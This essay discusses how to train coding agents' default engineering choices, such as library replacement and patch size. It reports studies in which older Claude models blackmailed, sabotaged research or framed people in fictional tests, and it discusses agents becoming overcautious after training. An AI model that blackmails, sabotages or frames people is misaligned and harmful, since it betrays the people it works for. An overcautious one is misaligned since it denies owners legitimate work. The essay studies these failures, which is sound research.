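A reward indicates which behaviour scored well, but not why. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) tested whether giving reasons helps. It used older Claude models that sometimes behaved badly in fictional tests where an agent could blackmail somebody, sabotage research or frame a person for a crime.

Claude Sonnet 4 took such an opportunity 22% of the time on average. The researchers first trained it on about 10,000 examples in which an AI resisted very similar temptations, but the rate fell only to 15%. They then produced new examples by giving the model extra instructions about acting ethically, and deleted these instructions before training. In these examples, the AI made the right choice and also discussed its values. Training on them cut the rate to about 3%.

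In a third set of examples, which looked quite different from the tests, a user described an ethical dilemma and Claude gave advice. With only 3 million tokens, this set worked as well as about 85 million tokens of examples modelled on the tests, and the resulting model also did better on a broader audit of its behaviour. The quality of the advice was crucial. Claude rewrote each answer to fit its constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should act and why. When the researchers left out this step, the rate of bad behaviour rose to 19%.

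Engineering examples could follow the same pattern. Developers might ask whether to replace an old payment library, and the answers might explain which past faults its odd-looking code guards against, how much the tests cover and who would fix a new library if it broke at night. A model that learned this reasoning might keep Bull in the web shop but replace a library with an unpatched security hole, whereas a model trained only on examples of agents keeping old libraries might keep both.

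Kutasov and colleagues tested blackmail, sabotage, framing and general alignment, but not technical stances. Their task was easier in one respect, because nearly everyone agrees that an agent shouldn't blackmail people. Experienced engineers disagree about when to replace a library, so the examples would have to teach a model how to weigh reasons that sometimes conflict.

The reasons in an example may also affect a model's skill. When Shen and colleagues deleted the teacher's reasoning from their coding examples and kept only its actions, the share of problems solved fell from 41% to 23%. However, that reasoning was the teacher's private working, whereas Kutasov and colleagues improved the explanation that the user sees.

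Training a model on advice might not change what it installs as an agent. Kutasov and colleagues attribute much of the older models' bad behaviour to safety training that consisted almost entirely of conversations without tools. But their advice examples were also conversations, and training on them improved the model's behaviour when it had tools. Adding tool descriptions to other training conversations also helped, even though the model never needed the tools. To see whether training on advice works for code, developers would have to check the finished list of dependencies rather than the model's advice.

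Kutasov and colleagues also trained models on documents about the constitution, mixed with stories about AIs that behave well. In one experiment, this reduced the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. In another, the benefit of such documents lasted through later reinforcement learning. Documents also taught the models facts better than conversations with the same content did. A developer should therefore probably use documents to teach a model that BullMQ is the rewrite of Bull, and worked examples to teach it when to switch.

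### What the published principles imply for code

OpenAI's counterpart to the constitution is its Model Spec, which describes how the company wants its models to behave. *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026) characterizes the Spec as a set of principles and rules of action and the constitution as more concerned with character. Either approach could influence a model's engineering choices without mentioning any library.

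The extra instructions that Kutasov and colleagues used give some idea of how the constitution could change these defaults. The most effective version told the model to respect established norms and be open about its actions. If it considered a rule unjust, it should argue for changing the rule and leave the decision to people. An agent that applied this attitude to code would build the email job on Bull, tell the owner about its doubts and let the owner decide. The study doesn't address whether a model would make that connection between ethics and package management.

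The October 2026 update to the Model Spec deals with defaults more directly. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* says models should use good judgment where their instructions don't cover a situation, while staying faithful to what people intend. An agent is in this situation when it has to choose a job library for an owner who never mentioned one. The update organises the Spec around five values. One of these, care, clearly applies to engineering, since it includes following professional norms and doing work that people can rely on, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026).

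But developers disagree about professional norms, as Eclipse and npm developers do over breaking changes, so an agent can follow this principle only if it first works out whose norms apply. A new part of the Spec on context may help, since it explains how a model should use earlier conversations and other evidence to understand what people want. A project's change history would be useful evidence.

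The Spec's guidance on side effects is easier to apply. OpenAI's *our approach to the model spec* expects agents to fill in missing details while carefully controlling the real-world effects of their actions. In the previous version of the Spec, OpenAI (2025) listed controlling side effects and staying within bounds as ways to limit the damage from a model's mistakes. Replacing Bull while adding an email job could well count as a side effect, because it would move the older feature to different software without the owner having asked for that.

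Mowshowitz notes that the October 2026 version made controlling side effects a principle that users can explicitly override. He regrets the change, but it suits software work, where an owner may want an agent to modernise everything it touches. The default still protects owners who don't override it.

The new Spec also warns against a model that "privately decides what someone 'really' wants". According to Mowshowitz's summary, the model should check with the user when it sees an opportunity the user might welcome. This supports finishing the job on Bull and suggesting BullMQ separately. But he also reports that when a request is ambiguous, a model should cover every possibility if it can. A coding agent that took this too far could add more of the checks and fallbacks that already make agents' repairs too long.

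Mowshowitz's main criticism is that many of the new examples have obvious answers and so don't teach a model what to do in difficult cases. An engineering example in which an agent must decide whether to delete a customer database would have the same problem. A more useful example would give two defensible choices, such as Bull and BullMQ, and then change one fact about the shop so that the other choice becomes better.

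### Training that doesn't carry over

Good principles are of little use if a model applies them only in situations like those it trained on. Lindsey (2026) writes in *Interpretability team priorities update* that alignment training often generalises poorly, and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. The update came from the same company as *Teaching Claude Why*, seven months later. Lindsey discusses alignment and character in general and doesn't report a test of technical stances.

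OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* reports similar difficulties. OpenAI researchers trained a model on the documents about AI systems behaving badly that Tice and colleagues had used. The model behaved worse in situations close to those in the documents, but the effect mostly disappeared after further training in reasoning. On more realistic tests with conversations and agents, models scored similarly whether the documents they were trained on described good or bad behaviour.

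OpenAI describes these as early results, and they concern a single model. The two studies' findings conflict on whether a disposition learned from documents survives the rest of post-training, but this isn't a direct contradiction, because Kutasov and colleagues used different documents, models and later training. A preference about software could be even less likely to survive, since reinforcement learning on coding tasks would act directly on the same behaviour. If those tasks reward only passing tests, the reward does nothing to preserve a learned reluctance to replace old libraries.

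Kutasov and colleagues also show that success on a narrow test can mislead developers. After Anthropic trained Claude Sonnet 4.5 on situations resembling its blackmail test, the model's blackmail rate fell almost to zero. But in situations far from the training examples, the model misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5. A developer who trains and tests an agent on JavaScript job queues could be misled in the same way. The paired tasks that measure a stance can be used to check training only if the developer keeps most of them out of the training data, ideally including all the tasks in some programming languages.

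The harness can also limit generalisation. Shen and colleagues found that their agent performed much worse when its tools or output format differed even slightly from training, and that it sometimes got stuck verifying edits it had already made correctly. Their finding concerns skill, but a trained habit of making small edits could be just as sensitive, and an agent might return to long edits in a harness it wasn't trained in.

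### Instructions and checks are easier to undo

A team that dislikes its agent's defaults can add a line to the project's instruction file instead of waiting for a new model. If the line has bad effects, deleting it restores the old behaviour in the next session. The team can also add automatic checks, such as the YUL hook that blocks stale versions, or a repair step like RefUntangle, which Tian and colleagues apply after the agent writes its patch. These measures don't change the model, so a mistake in one affects only the projects that use it.

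A mistake in training reaches every user of the model at once. Users can try to override the new default with instructions, but most of them can't tell that anything has changed. The developer can't correct the mistake without training and testing another version.

Checks are also easier to inspect. When YUL forces an agent to give up an old release that it had good reason to choose, the team can read the rule responsible and write an exception. A model's parameters contain no comparable rule, so developers have to run the model many times to infer what it has learned, and they may miss the case that matters.

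Instructions and checks can't entirely replace training. A request for minimal edits seems to do little when an agent works on a whole project. A program can check a version number far more easily than it can determine whether Bull still suits the shop. A shop owner who doesn't know that job libraries exist won't write a rule about them. For such people, training is the main way to improve the agent's choices, apart from the instructions that the harness's developer writes for everyone.

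The best way to divide the work between training, instruction files and lookups probably depends on how much projects differ. Nearly every owner would want an agent to mention that it has replaced a library, so training can safely teach that. Communities differ on whether to accept breaking changes, so that preference belongs in the project's instruction file. Facts that change every week, such as the latest version of a package, are best looked up when needed.

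### Too much caution

Training against one fault can easily produce the opposite one. Agents already seem to restructure code less than developers do, and most of the extra lines in their patches are tests and documentation. If developers responded to a few spectacular rewrites by penalizing every extra line in training, the penalty would mainly remove tests and make agents restructure code even less.

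Paired tasks can reveal whether training has made an agent too cautious, provided that caution is the wrong choice in some of them. Suppose (with invented numbers) that before training, an agent keeps a package with little recent activity in 80% of runs when the package is sound, and in 30% when it has an unpatched security hole. After training, the figures are 98% and 85%. The rise from 30% to 85% shows that the agent has largely stopped responding to a good reason for replacing a package. Tests on the sound package alone would have suggested that the training had worked.

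Developers should also check what the agent does in place of the behaviour they discouraged. An agent that has learned to avoid new packages may write its own untested job queue, and one that has learned to avoid long patches may split a large change into five small pull requests. In both cases the measured behaviour would improve, but the owner's problem would remain.

### Whose taste should training teach?

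Preference training can turn a slight majority among raters into a nearly universal default. Suppose 60% of raters want an agent to keep an old function beside its replacement, as Eclipse developers do, and 40% want it to remove the old one. Before training, the model does each half the time. Under the objective above, the loss is lowest when σ(βm) equals 0.6, so βm is 0.41. With β = 0.1, m is about 4.1, and the odds of keeping the function rise by a factor of e^4.1, or nearly 60. After training, the model keeps it about 98% of the time.

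The 40% have almost no influence on the result, although their view may be right for their own projects. A larger β would preserve more of the disagreement. With β = 0.5, the model would keep the function 69% of the time. But it would choose at random, so it would still be wrong for many projects of both kinds.

It would be better to tell the model which project it is working on and choose the preferred answer accordingly. The preferred answer in a preference pair should keep the old function if the project is an Eclipse plugin, but remove it if the project is an npm package whose maintainers regularly remove old functions and mark the change in the version number. The model would then learn to look for and follow each project's norms rather than one community's rule. It should be capable of this, since agents already follow a project's conventions when told to.

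Rewards can also impose one community's taste, even without raters. The examples in SERA came from 121 Python projects, and other training sets also draw heavily on popular Python code with good tests. If reference patches come from such projects, their maintainers' idea of a reasonable patch becomes the standard for everyone. That standard could suit Linux kernel developers poorly, because they are expected to fix all the internal code that a change affects and so often need very long patches.

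Developers can find many of these problems before training by putting a proposed default into the system prompt and running the paired tasks with projects from several communities. If the agent becomes too cautious in Haskell or too quick to break interfaces in Eclipse plugins, they can reword the instruction within minutes. Once it works, they can record the agent's answers with the instruction, remove the instruction and train on the answers, as Kutasov and colleagues did with their ethical instructions.
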